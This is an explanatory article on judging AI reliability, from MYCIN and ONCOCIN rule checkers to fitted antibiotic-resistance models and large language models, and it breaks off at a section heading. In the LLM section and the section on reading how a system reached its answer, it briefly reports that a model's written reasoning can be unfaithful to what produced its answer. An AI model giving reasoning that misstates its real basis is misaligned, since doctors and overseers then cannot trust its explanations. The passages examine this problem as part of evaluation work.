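# Measuring the reliability of AI systems, from rule-based expert systems to large language models

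## From hand-written rules to language models, and what reliability means

The reliability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is, roughly, how dependably it does what people built it to do. Since the 1970s, researchers have built AI systems to advise on serious matters, such as which drug a patient should get, and the usual way of building them has changed twice. Early systems applied if-then rules that people wrote. From about the 1990s, most new systems relied on numbers fitted to data. Since about 2020, attention has moved to large language models (LLMs), neural networks that write text one fragment at a time.

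With these changes, the evidence that a system will work has changed too, because each kind of system gives people something different to examine. The difference is clearest when all of them face the same question, such as which antibiotic a doctor should choose for a patient with an infection when the choice must be made before the laboratory has finished identifying the bacterium.

### Rules that people wrote

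An expert system applies if-then rules, taken from human specialists, to the facts of one case. As Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, explains, the rules sit apart from the program that applies them, which engineers call the inference engine. The best-known medical example is MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised on bacterial infections. It had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, prints several of them. RULE037, in slightly plainer words than the original, runs:

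> IF the organism has not been identified with certainty,
> and it stains gram-negative,
> and it is rod-shaped,
> and it is aerobic (grows in the presence of oxygen),
> THEN conclude, with weight .8, that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae.

The Gram stain is a dye test that sorts bacteria into two large groups, and the Enterobacteriaceae are the family that includes *E. coli*.

MYCIN works backward from a goal. To find out what the organism is, the program collects every rule whose conclusion bears on that, and goes through each rule's conditions. For each condition it looks for a stored value, then for another rule that could supply one, and failing that it puts a question to the doctor on the screen. Shortliffe works through a case with a version of RULE037 that lacks the opening condition. The record for the organism holds "gram-negative" at 1.0, "rod" at .8 and "aerobic" at .6. A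 condition at .2 or below would have stopped the rule. None is that low, so the program keeps the lowest figure, .6, as its support for the whole "if" part, and the conclusion enters the record with the rule's own .8 scaled down to match. (The weights are "certainty factors", which are not probabilities.)

Other rules deal with drugs. RULE060 applies once the organism is *Bacteroides*, and lists clindamycin and chloramphenicol at .99, erythromycin at .57, and two weaker options. RULE145 removes five drugs from the list, including clindamycin, if the patient has meningitis. A reader can see from these two rules, without running the program, that a top choice for *Bacteroides* is ruled out when the patient has meningitis, and a specialist who disagrees can point to the line that is wrong.

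According to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, MYCIN could at first explain its diagnoses but not its specific choices of treatment. Its builders had been unable to express the final choice of drug as rules, so they wrote it as ordinary program code. Their colleague William Clancey later mostly fixed this with a rewrite that used an algorithm to propose treatments and rules to judge them.

### Weights fitted to past cases

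A statistical model instead gets its behaviour from records of past cases. In *Development of a Machine Learning Prediction Model to Select Empirical Antibiotics*, Kim, Park and Rhie (2021) used data from adult patients at a Korean hospital whose urine the laboratory had cultured and tested against antibiotics. They had each patient's diagnoses, prescriptions and laboratory values, as well as the "label", or known answer, of whether the bacterium had resisted the drug. They fitted the model to three quarters of the data and tested it on the remaining quarter.

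Their method was a form of logistic regression, which is simple enough to write out. Each fact about the patient becomes a number *x*, each *x* has a weight *b*, and the model adds them up:

*z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

probability of resistance = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Fitting means finding the weights. A program starts with arbitrary weights, computes a probability for every past case and compares it with the laboratory result. It then adjusts the weights to make the recorded results more probable, and repeats this until further adjustment stops helping. For a new patient, the doctor gets an estimated chance of resistance to each drug and can prefer one with a low chance.

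Anyone inspecting such a model sees a table of weights. *Development of Predictive Models to Inform a Novel Risk Categorization Framework* has one for urinary infections with *E. coli*. For resistance to the drug combination trimethoprim–sulfamethoxazole, a record of earlier treatment with it adds 0.66 to *z*. This multiplies the odds of resistance by about 1.9, so a patient who would otherwise have had a 20 percent chance of a resistant infection now has about 33 percent. A doctor would expect this, since bacteria that remain after treatment with a drug are more likely to be resistant to it. But the same table gives Black patients 0.47 more than white patients for resistance to nitrofurantoin, another common drug, and doesn't explain why. The weight might reflect differences in earlier care, where people live, or which patients get tested. Unlike a rule in MYCIN, which came from a specialist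 who could defend it, a fitted weight is an association in the data that someone has to explain afterwards.

Weights can still be very informative. In *Predicting antibiotic susceptibility in urinary tract infection with artificial intelligence*, the odds that nitrofurantoin will work are about 378 times as high if it worked against the patient's previous infection. An inspector can tell from this number that the model relies heavily on old laboratory results, and can guess that it will do worse for patients who have none. Other fitted models are harder to inspect. *Artificial Intelligence in the Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance* describes "ensemble" models for hospital patients, which pool the outputs of several fitted models, so an inspector has no single short table to read.

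### Text drawn from probabilities

An LLM is also a fitted model, but it predicts text. Its developers split a huge body of writing into tokens (words or pieces of words) and fit the network's weights, often many billions of them, so that it gives high probability to the token that came next in the text. Further training, partly on human ratings of answers, makes it follow instructions better.

To answer a question, the network takes the text so far and computes a score *s* for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

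probability of token *i* = e^(*s*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*s*ⱼ/*T*)

When the "temperature" setting, *T*, is near zero, almost all the probability goes to the most likely token, and higher values spread it more evenly. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. It repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end.

Suppose the prompt describes our patient, and the answer so far reads "I would start with". The network might give nitrofurantoin a probability of 0.55 and trimethoprim–sulfamethoxazole 0.30, and split the rest among other words (the figures are invented). More than half the time, the doctor reads a recommendation for nitrofurantoin. Nearly a third of the time, trimethoprim–sulfamethoxazole is drawn instead, and because the drawn word is now part of the input, the sentences that follow will usually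 justify that drug. Many recent models write out their working before they answer, but they produce it by the same process, so a chance draw early on can change the working that follows.

Such differences occur in practice. For *User Beware*, researchers ran the same drug-dosing prompts, about patients with kidney impairment, three times on each of six LLM products. The recommended daily dose varied by 50 percent on average for the most consistent product and by 469 percent for the least consistent. Lowering the temperature may not eliminate these differences. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, note that outputs can differ even when the program always takes the most probable token, because of details of the software and hardware.

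The inspector therefore has a sampled paragraph, which is easier to read than a table of weights and contains claims to check, such as whether the guideline it cites exists and recommends that drug. These checks are worth doing. *Recent advancements in artificial intelligence applications for the mitigation of antimicrobial resistance* reports a comparison in which six LLMs identified the infection in 92 to 100 percent of written cases, but some cited national prescribing guidelines incorrectly. A harder problem is that the reasons in the paragraph may not be what produced the answer. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) contrast LLMs with expert systems, whose reasoning was a chain of explicit rules, and note that an LLM's written reasoning can be unfaithful to the process behind its conclusion even if the conclusion is right. The inspector could also ask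 for the network's weights, but no single one of the billions of weights represents "took this drug last year".

### Why the field moved, and what stayed

Expert systems declined in large part because they were expensive to build and maintain. MYCIN's builders found it useless to ask specialists to tell them everything they knew, so they had to draw out the rules by discussing one difficult patient after another. Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* describes how this work became the job of a "knowledge engineer", who interviewed experts, drafted rules, ran them on test cases, traced each error back through the chain of rules, and returned to the expert to fix it. Companies then had to keep the rules up to date. At the computer maker DEC, the showcase for expert systems, XCON began with 480 rules and turned customers' orders into working computer configurations. DEC credited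 it and a related system with saving over $40 million a year, but by 1989 the company had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, which few other firms could afford. Senator adds that the systems were brittle, giving poor answers at the edge of what their rules covered, and that they could not learn as the world changed. Investment had reached around a billion dollars a year by 1985, but the boom was over by the end of the decade.

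Meanwhile, statistical methods had been succeeding in other areas. From the 1970s, a group at IBM under Frederick Jelinek approached speech recognition by using recordings and text to estimate the most probable sequence of words. Around 1990, members of the group applied the same approach to translation, using the French and English records of the Canadian parliament instead of rules written by linguists. The approach appealed to people who had paid for knowledge engineering, because data could now replace part of the expert's work.

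Neural networks with many layers needed more computing power than the 1980s could offer. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the same cheap general-purpose computers that displaced expert systems later made these "deep" networks practical. In 2012 one of them won the main image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15 percent, compared with about 26 percent for the runner-up. The transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, followed in 2017. In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which could take on a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without further training, so one model could do the work of many single-purpose ones. ChatGPT brought such models to the public in late 2022. Senator counted the paper titles mentioning large language models at AAAI, a leading AI conference, and found one in 2022, two in 2023,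 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025.

The generations overlapped far more than this chronology suggests. Diagnosis programs based on probabilities existed alongside MYCIN, and Shortliffe compared his rules with theirs. Kim and colleagues fitted their antibiotic model a year after GPT-3. Rules stayed in use too. Oracle and other database makers built rule processing into their products, and a private company still licenses Cyc, an attempt begun in the 1980s to write down common sense, which has grown to 30 million rules. Rules are also used to check LLMs. July 2024 guidance on generative AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists rule-based filters among the ways to catch harmful output. In *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing*, Antonie, Ionescu and colleagues (2026) want an LLM's antibiotic choices checked against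 auditable prescribing constraints before any hospital uses them. A system for our patient could reasonably use an LLM to talk to the doctor, a fitted model to estimate resistance and a written rule to block any drug the patient is allergic to.

### Reliability, verification and validation

Engineers defined reliability long before these systems existed. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) takes its definition from an international standard: the ability of an item to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions and for a given time. "As required" means that somebody has to write down what counts as a failure. For the antibiotic adviser, that might be recommending a drug that the bacterium resists or that the patient cannot safely take. The conditions might be adults with suspected urinary infections at one hospital. The period matters because resistance spreads and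 software changes. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence about one configuration may no longer hold once someone changes the model, the prompt or a connected tool. The same must have been true of MYCIN, whose number of rules more than doubled in three years.

Pan and colleagues also extend the definition to cover systems that generate their reasoning. They count a correct answer reached through an invalid argument as a failure, and they count it as a success if the system notices a gap in its argument and hands the case to a human. Some will object that a patient who gets the right drug for a bad reason recovers just as fast. The case for the stricter definition is that reliability concerns future cases, and a bad argument that happened to work once is a poor guide to them. Evaluators who choose different definitions will report different figures for the same system.

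Average accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is a different quantity. Some of the gap is arithmetic. If a system gets each case right with probability 0.99, independently, it gets through a hundred cases without a mistake with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. The rest of the gap has to do with how the failures fall. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, observe that accuracy alone cannot separate a system that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random equally often. Take two advisers, and ten equally common types of patient:

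- Adviser A is right every time for eight of the types and wrong every time for the other two.
- Adviser B is right eight times in ten for every type, with no pattern to its errors.

Both advisers are 80 percent accurate. But once the hospital knows which two types adviser A gets wrong, it can send those patients to a doctor and use A for everyone else without error. In the engineers' terms, A is fully reliable under narrower conditions. Adviser B has no such conditions, so the hospital would have to check all of B's answers.

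Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation means checking whether it does the real job well enough for its users. In the examples from NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a standard on testing AI, a software company verifies that its product matches what the client ordered, and an organisation buying an AI system validates that it meets the business need. For MYCIN, looking for contradictory rules is verification, and checking whether infectious-disease specialists would accept its advice, as later evaluations did, is validation. A system can pass one and fail the other. Senator remarks that even a program that solved medical diagnosis would not have helped doctors much, because diagnosis is a small part of their work.

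These terms have not always had these meanings. In *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, a survey of how expert-system builders checked their work, Preece uses "validation" for the whole process. He calls the part that gives yes-or-no results "verification" and the part whose results need interpreting "evaluation". The definitions are still not settled. In August 2026, NIST opened a comment period on its document *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and the first item on which it asked for views was the definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

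### The claim that older methods no longer suffice

Many people who write about testing LLMs hold that earlier methods of assurance are insufficient for these models. Zheng and colleagues argue that conventional testing, which relies on exact expected outputs and complete specifications, is often inadequate for LLMs. Other sources are more cautious. NIST's 2024 guidance says that current pre-release tests of generative AI may be inadequate or may not match the settings where people will use it. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) says that fixed test suites remain useful but may be insufficient over a system's lifetime.

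Zheng and colleagues give five reasons, some newer than others. LLM outputs vary from run to run, many questions have more than one acceptable answer, the models produce fluent falsehoods, small changes of wording can change the answer, and the requirements are often as vague as "be helpful". The variation between runs and the fluent falsehoods look new compared with MYCIN, which applied fixed rules to the facts it had. Sensitivity to wording also looks new, if only because MYCIN's builders had doctors reply mostly in single words, which left little wording to vary. But the lack of one correct answer was a problem for expert systems too. Preece lists, among the chief issues of the years before 1982, what standard an expert system should have to meet and how many test cases were enough, and both were still under investigation when he wrote. Vague requirements are not new either, since Preece's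 example of a goal that needs interpretation, "performs acceptably", is hardly more precise than "be helpful".

The location of the break is also in some doubt. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) places it earlier, at machine learning in general. Traditional software tests assume that the same input gives the same output and that somebody can state the right output beforehand. According to the paper, fitted models had already upset both assumptions, because retraining can change their outputs and their correctness may hold only on average. Pan and colleagues, who come from reliability engineering, think the established principles still provide a usable foundation, though they also call for new measurements and safeguards.

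The word "insufficient" could mean that a method yields no useful evidence about an LLM, or only that it yields less than a hospital would need before trusting one. The weaker claim would be unsurprising, since no single method was enough for MYCIN either. The stronger claim has to be checked separately for each method. Comparing the output with one expected sentence clearly works poorly when the LLM writes a new paragraph each time, but patients who received a drug that did not work can be counted the same way whatever produced the advice.

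## Checking the rules for conflicts and gaps

The rules of an expert system follow a fixed format, so a program can read them and search for faults before anyone runs a case. This is a form of verification. According to Preece, the first such tool is generally thought to be the one Stanford researchers built in 1982 for ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised on cancer treatment.

Its builders, Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, gave two reasons in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* for not relying on test cases alone. Even hundreds of test runs rarely guarantee that a knowledge base is free of errors. And a new expert system may be unable to run any cases until it has most of its rules, whereas a checking program can start on a half-finished set.

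### Five kinds of fault

Suwa and colleagues defined conflict, redundancy, subsumption and missing rules, and later tools also checked for circular chains. The table gives an invented pair of rules to illustrate each.

| Fault | First rule | Second rule | The problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | If the kidneys are impaired, halve the dose. | If the kidneys are impaired, give the full dose. | Both rules apply to the same patient, with incompatible results. |
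| Redundancy | If the patient is feverish and confused, order a blood culture. | If the patient is confused and feverish, order a blood culture. | Both rules apply in the same situation, with the same result. |
| Subsumption | If the patient is feverish, order a blood culture. | If the patient is feverish and over 65, order a blood culture. | Whenever the second rule applies, the first has already covered the case. |
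| Missing rule | If the infection is mild, give tablets. | If the infection is severe, give an injection. | The system also accepts "moderate", and neither rule covers it. |
| Circular chain | If the infection is resistant, the patient needs a reserve drug. | If the patient needs a reserve drug, the infection is resistant. | Each conclusion depends on the other, so the program may loop forever. |

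A program can find most conflicts and gaps by comparing the text of the rules, but it sometimes needs a little information about the world. It can detect that "half" and "full" conflict if someone has specified that a dose has only one value, but an expert has to declare "male" and "pregnant" incompatible before it can detect that conflict.

### The cytoxan table

ONCOCIN advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic on patients in trials of experimental treatments. Each trial had a protocol that set the drugs, doses and visits, so that researchers could compare results between patients. A rule in ONCOCIN sets the value of one quantity, such as a dose, and has a "context" listing the drugs or drug combinations it covers. Rule 75, for example, covers all the drugs in two chemotherapies. It sets the dose at 75 percent of the previous one if a patient is restarting after an aborted cycle of treatment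 and the blood counts do not require a lower dose.

ONCOCIN's rules carried no weights, and the program knew every value with certainty. It also stopped looking once a rule had supplied the value it needed. "Default" rules came last, in case no ordinary rule applied. With these conventions, the checker could work as follows:

1. Put together all the rules that conclude about the same quantity in the same context.
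2. List every condition that these rules mention, with its possible values.
3. Draw up a table of every combination of those values, and enter the rules that apply to each combination and what they conclude.
4. Look for combinations with two ordinary rules, which either conflict or repeat each other, and for combinations with no rule.

Suwa and colleagues show the result for seven rules that set the dose of the drug cytoxan in CVP chemotherapy. The rules depend on whether the blood counts call for a lower dose, the current chemotherapy cycle, and how many cycles have passed since the patient had significant radiation. Both cycle numbers could be any whole number, but only 1 appears in the rules, so the program uses two values for each, "1" and "other". Three conditions with two values each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Doses are in milligrams per square metre of body surface.

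| | Counts call for lower dose? | First chemotherapy cycle? | First cycle after radiation? | Rules and doses | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | No | Yes | Yes | Rule 80: 250 | |
| C2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rules 667 and 67: 250, reduced for blood counts | Redundancy |
| C3 | No | Yes | No | Rule 76 (default): previous dose plus 50 | |
| C4 | Yes | Yes | No | None | Missing rule |
| C5 | No | No | Yes | Rule 82: 250 or previous dose, whichever is lower | |
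| C6 | Yes | No | Yes | Rule 600: 250 or previous dose, whichever is lower. Rule 69: the same, reduced for blood counts | Conflict |
| C7 | No | No | No | Rule 76 (default): previous dose plus 50 | |
| C8 | Yes | No | No | None | Missing rule |

Rule 76 also fits C1 and C5, but it causes no conflict there because it is a default, which the program tries only if the ordinary rules fail. In C6 both rules are ordinary, and the patient's blood counts call for a lower dose, which only rule 69 gives. Rule 600 reaches the same conclusion that rule 82 reaches for patients with normal counts, so someone may have entered rule 600 with the wrong condition.

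The two gaps, C4 and C8, are really one, because in both the blood counts require a lower dose and the patient is not in the first cycle after radiation. ONCOCIN had no dose for such a patient, and the default doesn't apply because it requires normal counts. For each gap, the checker could print a draft rule in English with the conclusion left blank for the cancer specialist to fill in.

The team ran the checker throughout ONCOCIN's construction. In *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, a later version of their paper, they report that it found missing rules the specialist had overlooked. It also found conflicts and redundancies, usually because a rule had the wrong context and was therefore in the wrong table. It once proposed a rule for a combination that made no medical sense. When the team discussed why, they realised that several yes-no questions were really alternative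 answers to a single question. Both the specialists and the engineers found the tables much easier to read than a list of rules.

### From pairs of rules to chains

The ONCOCIN checker examined one table at a time, so it could not find faults that arise when one rule uses another's conclusion. *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) compares the checker with four later tools whose checks were progressively more extensive.

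Lockheed built CHECK in the mid-1980s for its own expert systems. CHECK compares the conditions of every pair of rules, then their conclusions, and records whether they are the same, different or in conflict, or whether one contains the other. For instance, two rules with the same conditions and the same conclusion are redundant. Another table shows which rules' conclusions appear in which rules' conditions, and a loop in that table means the rules form a circular chain. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1987) lists ten kinds of fault that CHECK could find, including unreachable conclusions. Comparing every pair takes a modest amount of computation, since 500 rules make 124,750 pairs.

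Comparing rules two at a time misses some faults. Suppose a system has three rules: professors have doctorates, people with doctorates are graduates, and professors are graduates. The third rule is redundant because it follows from the first two, but neither makes it redundant alone.

KB-Reducer, which Allen Ginsberg developed at AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1987, deals with this by working out, for each conclusion, the smallest sets of user inputs that lead to it. It starts with the rules that depend only on inputs and builds up from there. In an example from Preece and colleagues, a university's rules give these sets:

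- Student: {university member, enrolled}
- Staff: {university member, teacher}

The experts have declared that nobody can be both student and staff. KB-Reducer combines the two sets into {university member, enrolled, teacher}, finds that nothing forbids this combination, and reports a possible contradiction. Someone must then decide what is wrong. Here it may be the declaration, because universities employ some of their own students to teach.

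Lockheed's next tool, EVA, used theorem proving. To test whether a rule is needed, EVA removes it, assumes its conditions are true, and tries to prove its conclusion from the remaining rules. If the proof succeeds, the rule is redundant. To look for conflicts, EVA takes conclusions the experts have declared incompatible and works backward to see whether some set of inputs would produce them all.

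COVER, from Concordia University and Bell Canada, combined quick checks of single rules and pairs with a slower search through chains. It also looked for missing rules in a more practical way than ONCOCIN, whose method of listing every combination becomes impossible for large tables. One knowledge base of 144 rules had 49 conditions with three possible values each, which makes 3⁴⁹, or about 2.4 × 10²³, combinations. COVER needed to generate only about 11,000. It considers only conditions that existing rules connect. It starts with the smallest combinations, and once it finds a gap, it can skip every larger combination containing that gap. For cytoxan, this approach would report C4 and C8 as a single gap.

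Because of this shortcut, COVER may not detect a missing rule if the expert never thought to connect the two facts about a patient that the rule would link. A second specialist might catch this kind of omission.

### Faults in finished systems

The best evidence that these checks were useful comes from five expert systems that their developers had tested, considered satisfactory and delivered. Preece and Shinghal ran COVER on all five in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, and Preece gives the results for four of them in *Building the Right System Right*. DISPLAN, a planning system for Britain's health service with 405 rules and other objects, had 40 conflicts, 17 gaps, 5 redundancies and 4 circular chains. A smaller system that helped customers choose adhesive tape had 4 conflicts and 16 gaps, and a Bell Canada fault-diagnosis system with 1,060 objects had 10 conflicts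 and 7 redundancies.

Some of the faults were serious. NASA had a demonstration system for diagnosing failures in the Manned Maneuvering Unit, the jet-propelled backpack that astronauts wore outside the Space Shuttle. One rule was meant to detect a failure of the control electronics, but it never could, because it required both "aah off" and "gyro on", which could not be true together. The first condition should have been "aah on".

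In DISPLAN, one rule set "going home" to "no" for homeless patients. Another marked every item on the home-assessment list, including "going home", as irrelevant for them. Each rule looks reasonable by itself, but together they could give the same item both "no" and "irrelevant" as values.

Lockheed's *Validation of Knowledge Based Systems* (1991) describes DEVA, a version of EVA for the US defence research agency DARPA. DEVA also checked the NASA system and found that, of its 104 rules, four were redundant and many could never apply. According to Preece, Boeing used a later version of KB-Reducer on seven of its systems and found a variety of faults, though the tool needed a great deal of computing time. An early version had taken ten hours to check 570 rules.

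But counts like these don't include the faults the tools missed. To measure those, researchers have to plant faults and see how many the tools find. In *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*, Preece found only five studies of how well any of these techniques worked, and not all of them used planted faults.

In a 1993 study at the contractor Science Applications International Corp. (SAIC), Miller, Hayes and Mirsky had groups of developers and nuclear specialists search for planted faults in two expert systems from the nuclear power industry. The groups either read the rules unaided or used a checking tool. Those with a tool found almost twice as many faults, in 18 percent less time and with half as many false alarms. Groups using VERITE, an enhanced version of COVER, found 59 percent of the faults, and those using a simulated, more advanced tool found 69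 percent. SAIC's *Guidelines for the verification and validation of expert system software* calls this the first known behavioural experiment on any verification or validation activity.

A University of Minnesota study compared a checker with running test cases, which the SAIC experiment had not done. The researchers planted faults in a 41-rule system for chip manufacturing. The checker found between 19 and 38 percent of the faults, depending on the stage of development at which the researchers had introduced them. Test cases based on the system's intended functions found between 62 and 92 percent. Preece points out that this system was small enough to test exhaustively, which few industrial systems are, and that the checker could only compare pairs of rules.

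A study at the University of Savoie suggests that checking rules and running tests reveal largely different faults. Researchers planted faults in three versions of a 207-rule aerospace system and applied two rule checkers and a program that generated test cases. Each tool found at least 27 percent of the faults in every version, and together they found at least 61 percent. Fewer than 29 percent of the detected faults were found by more than one tool, so a developer who dropped any of the three would have missed many faults. Three versions of one system are too few for firm percentages, but the small overlap makes sense because a wrong number in a rule can produce a wrong answer without making the rules inconsistent.

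### Where the logic runs out

The size of the tables limits this kind of checking, because every additional yes-no condition doubles the number of combinations. Ten conditions give 1,024 combinations, and 30 give more than a billion. ONCOCIN's contexts kept its tables small, but some knowledge bases don't divide as well. Preece and colleagues had two in which over 90 percent of the rules drew conclusions about the same quantity, so nearly all the rules in each would have gone into one table. The worst case seems to be rare in practice. Preece and Shinghal found that chains of rules in their five systems were short, which kept even the exhaustive search manageable.

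Many reported faults also turn out to be harmless. Bell Canada's system had one rule that applied when four particular alarm lamps were lit and another that applied when three of the four were lit. COVER correctly reported this as subsumption, but the system still gave the right advice because it always tried the more specific rule first. COVER also reported a missing rule for when a technician had replaced a fuse that had not blown. Suwa and colleagues defined three kinds of inconsistency and considered only conflict certain to be an error. Even harmless reports can be worth reading, however. The Bell Canada rules worked only because of the order in which they had been typed, so an engineer who later rearranged them could have broken the system.

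A more serious limit is that consistent rules can still be wrong. If the specialist had written 2,500 instead of 250 in every cytoxan rule, the checker would have printed the same table, with the same redundancy, conflict and gaps, and would not have flagged the tenfold overdose. As Preece says, these programs work from the form of the existing rules and have no access to knowledge about the real world.

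The method is also inadequate for some rule-based systems. In OPS5 and similar rule languages, each rule that runs changes a shared store of facts, and this changes which rules can run next. A rule's effect therefore depends on when it runs, which comparing the rules' text will not reveal. Preece describes attempts to prove properties of such programs instead, but most had succeeded only on toy problems such as tic-tac-toe.

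Weighted rules also make conflicts and duplicates harder to assess. Two MYCIN rules may support different bacteria in the same patient without contradicting each other, because the program weighs evidence for both. Duplicate rules do more harm than they would without weights, because the program counts the same evidence twice. The checker that Stanford built for ONCOCIN would therefore not have worked unchanged on MYCIN. Preece and colleagues excluded weighted rules from their analysis because the meaning of the weights was poorly defined.

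### Why a neural network gives the checker nothing to read

All these tools need separate statements that each mean something on their own, so that a program can compare them. Fitted models don't have such statements. For example, a model might estimate the chance of antibiotic resistance from weighted facts about the patient. Its formula gives exactly one probability for every patient, even one unlike anybody in the training data, so the checks would never find a missing answer or two conflicting ones. The model would pass whatever its weights were, so passing is no evidence that its estimates are accurate.

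Models trained on data can still have gaps and conflicts. If a model is trained on hospital records that include no pregnant patients, it has a gap as real as the one in the cytoxan rules, but nothing in its weights shows where the gap is. An LLM can recommend a drug in one answer and warn against it in the next. Someone has to run the model and compare its answers to discover this, whereas the rule checkers only had to inspect the rules. Researchers can prove some properties of neural networks, but they first have to specify the property they want. The rule checkers could find a conflict without any specification, because a conflict is a fault in any set of rules.

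The checkers had fewer and fewer rules to check even before LLMs arrived. While building DEVA, Lockheed discovered that none of the DARPA projects it was meant for still used the kind of rules DEVA could read, so Lockheed tested it largely on artificial ones. By 2015, *Validation of knowledge-based systems: a reassessment of the field* reported that research on the subject had fallen drastically over the previous decade.

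Checking rules for conflicts and gaps yields no evidence about how an LLM itself works. The method is still useful if the LLM writes the rules and a conventional program applies them.

### Rules written by a language model

Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026), in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, use LLMs to do part of the knowledge engineer's job. A user supplies a topic, such as the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft. A program prompts the LLM for a limited number of related concepts and for the relations between them, such as "causes", "implies" or "written by". It repeats this for each new concept, down to a chosen depth. The program stores the replies in Prolog, a programming language built on logical facts and rules, along with the LLM's explanation of each relation. Prolog software checks the syntax, and a human expert can read and correct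 the file.

With Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.1, two models from 2025 that much stronger ones have since overtaken, 99.2 percent of 250 checked facts were correct, or 248 of them. To allow for luck in the sample, Garrido-Merchán and Puente use a standard bound on the gap between the accuracy in a sample of *n* facts and the true accuracy. With 95 percent confidence, the gap is at most

√(ln(2/0.05) / 2*n*) = √(3.69 / 500) ≈ 0.086

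so the true accuracy should be at least 0.992 − 0.086 = 0.906, provided that the checked facts were independent draws from the whole knowledge base.

This is a good result for a first draft, and it addresses the expense that was a major reason the expert-system boom ended. But an expert still has a lot to do. At 99.2 percent accuracy, a knowledge base of 10,000 facts would contain about 80 false ones, and at the lower bound on accuracy, about 940. The accuracy figure also doesn't account for facts the LLM left out. A syntax check will catch a missing bracket but not a contradiction. Tools like CHECK and COVER could help here, for example by finding loops among the "implies" relations, because the LLM's output is explicit enough for them to read.

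It is also unclear how far the result applies to a system like ONCOCIN. The LLMs mostly produced single facts and relations, not if-then rules with several conditions. An expert can check who wrote a story by looking it up, but to approve a rule for reducing a cytoxan dose, the expert has to think about every patient to whom it might apply.

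## Reading how a system reached its answer

The rule checkers needed no patients, but once a program has given advice about a patient, a doctor can also ask how it reached that advice. The program's explanation is evidence of reliability only if it reports what actually produced the advice. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) calls an explanation faithful if it identifies all the important causes of the output and correctly describes how they led to it. A convincing explanation can fail this test, as when a manager hires someone out of friendship and then cites their qualifications.

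### WHY and HOW in MYCIN

MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Shortliffe added a command that displayed the rule the program was working on, written in the programming language LISP. The team realised that an English translation would also help a doctor see why the program was asking a question. Randall Davis then turned the command into WHY and added a second command, HOW.

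Both commands use a record that MYCIN builds during the consultation. The record, described in *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977), is a tree of goals. Under each goal are the questions the program asked, the rules it tried, and the reason each unsuccessful rule failed.

In one example, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help to determine the organism's category. It has already established that the organism is a gram-negative rod that can grow with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. This rule is RULE037 with an extra condition. The doctor types WHY again, and MYCIN moves up a level, replying that the category will help to identify the organism.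 The doctor then asks HOW it established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, and MYCIN cites RULE027. When the doctor asks the same about the Gram stain, MYCIN replies that the doctor supplied the result in answer to question 11.

These explanations are faithful because MYCIN reaches its conclusions by applying rules, and its explanations are those same rules in English. The Stanford group later surveyed 200 physicians and found that good explanations were their most important requirement for a program that gives clinical advice.

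### Tracing an error to a missing rule

Davis also built TEIRESIAS, a program that used the record to help a specialist correct MYCIN. Davis (1979) works through a case in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*. MYCIN has concluded that a patient's blood infection may be due to *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas*, and the specialist objects to *Pseudomonas*. TEIRESIAS then works backward:

1. It displays the rule responsible, rule 184, which weakly supports *Pseudomonas* (.3) for certain gram-negative rods whose category is unknown. The specialist replies that the rule is correct but should not have applied, because MYCIN should have known the category, Enterobacteriaceae.
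2. It displays two rules that could have concluded this and marks the condition that stopped each one. One rule applies only if the Gram stain is unknown, and the other only if the patient caught the infection in hospital. The specialist replies that both are correct and that neither should have applied here.
3. That leaves a missing rule, so TEIRESIAS asks for one that would conclude Enterobacteriaceae for this patient.

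The specialist types in a rule about bloodstream infections and samples from normally sterile parts of the body. TEIRESIAS first translates it incorrectly, with four conditions instead of two, and the specialist corrects the translation.

Davis had created the fault by deleting a rule, so the example shows how the method works but not how often it succeeds. The method also needs a specialist who already knows the right answer, because nothing in the record marks a conclusion as wrong. Once the specialist has spotted an error, they can use the record to trace its cause in a few steps. The repair then helps every later patient to whom the new rule applies.

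### What MYCIN could not explain

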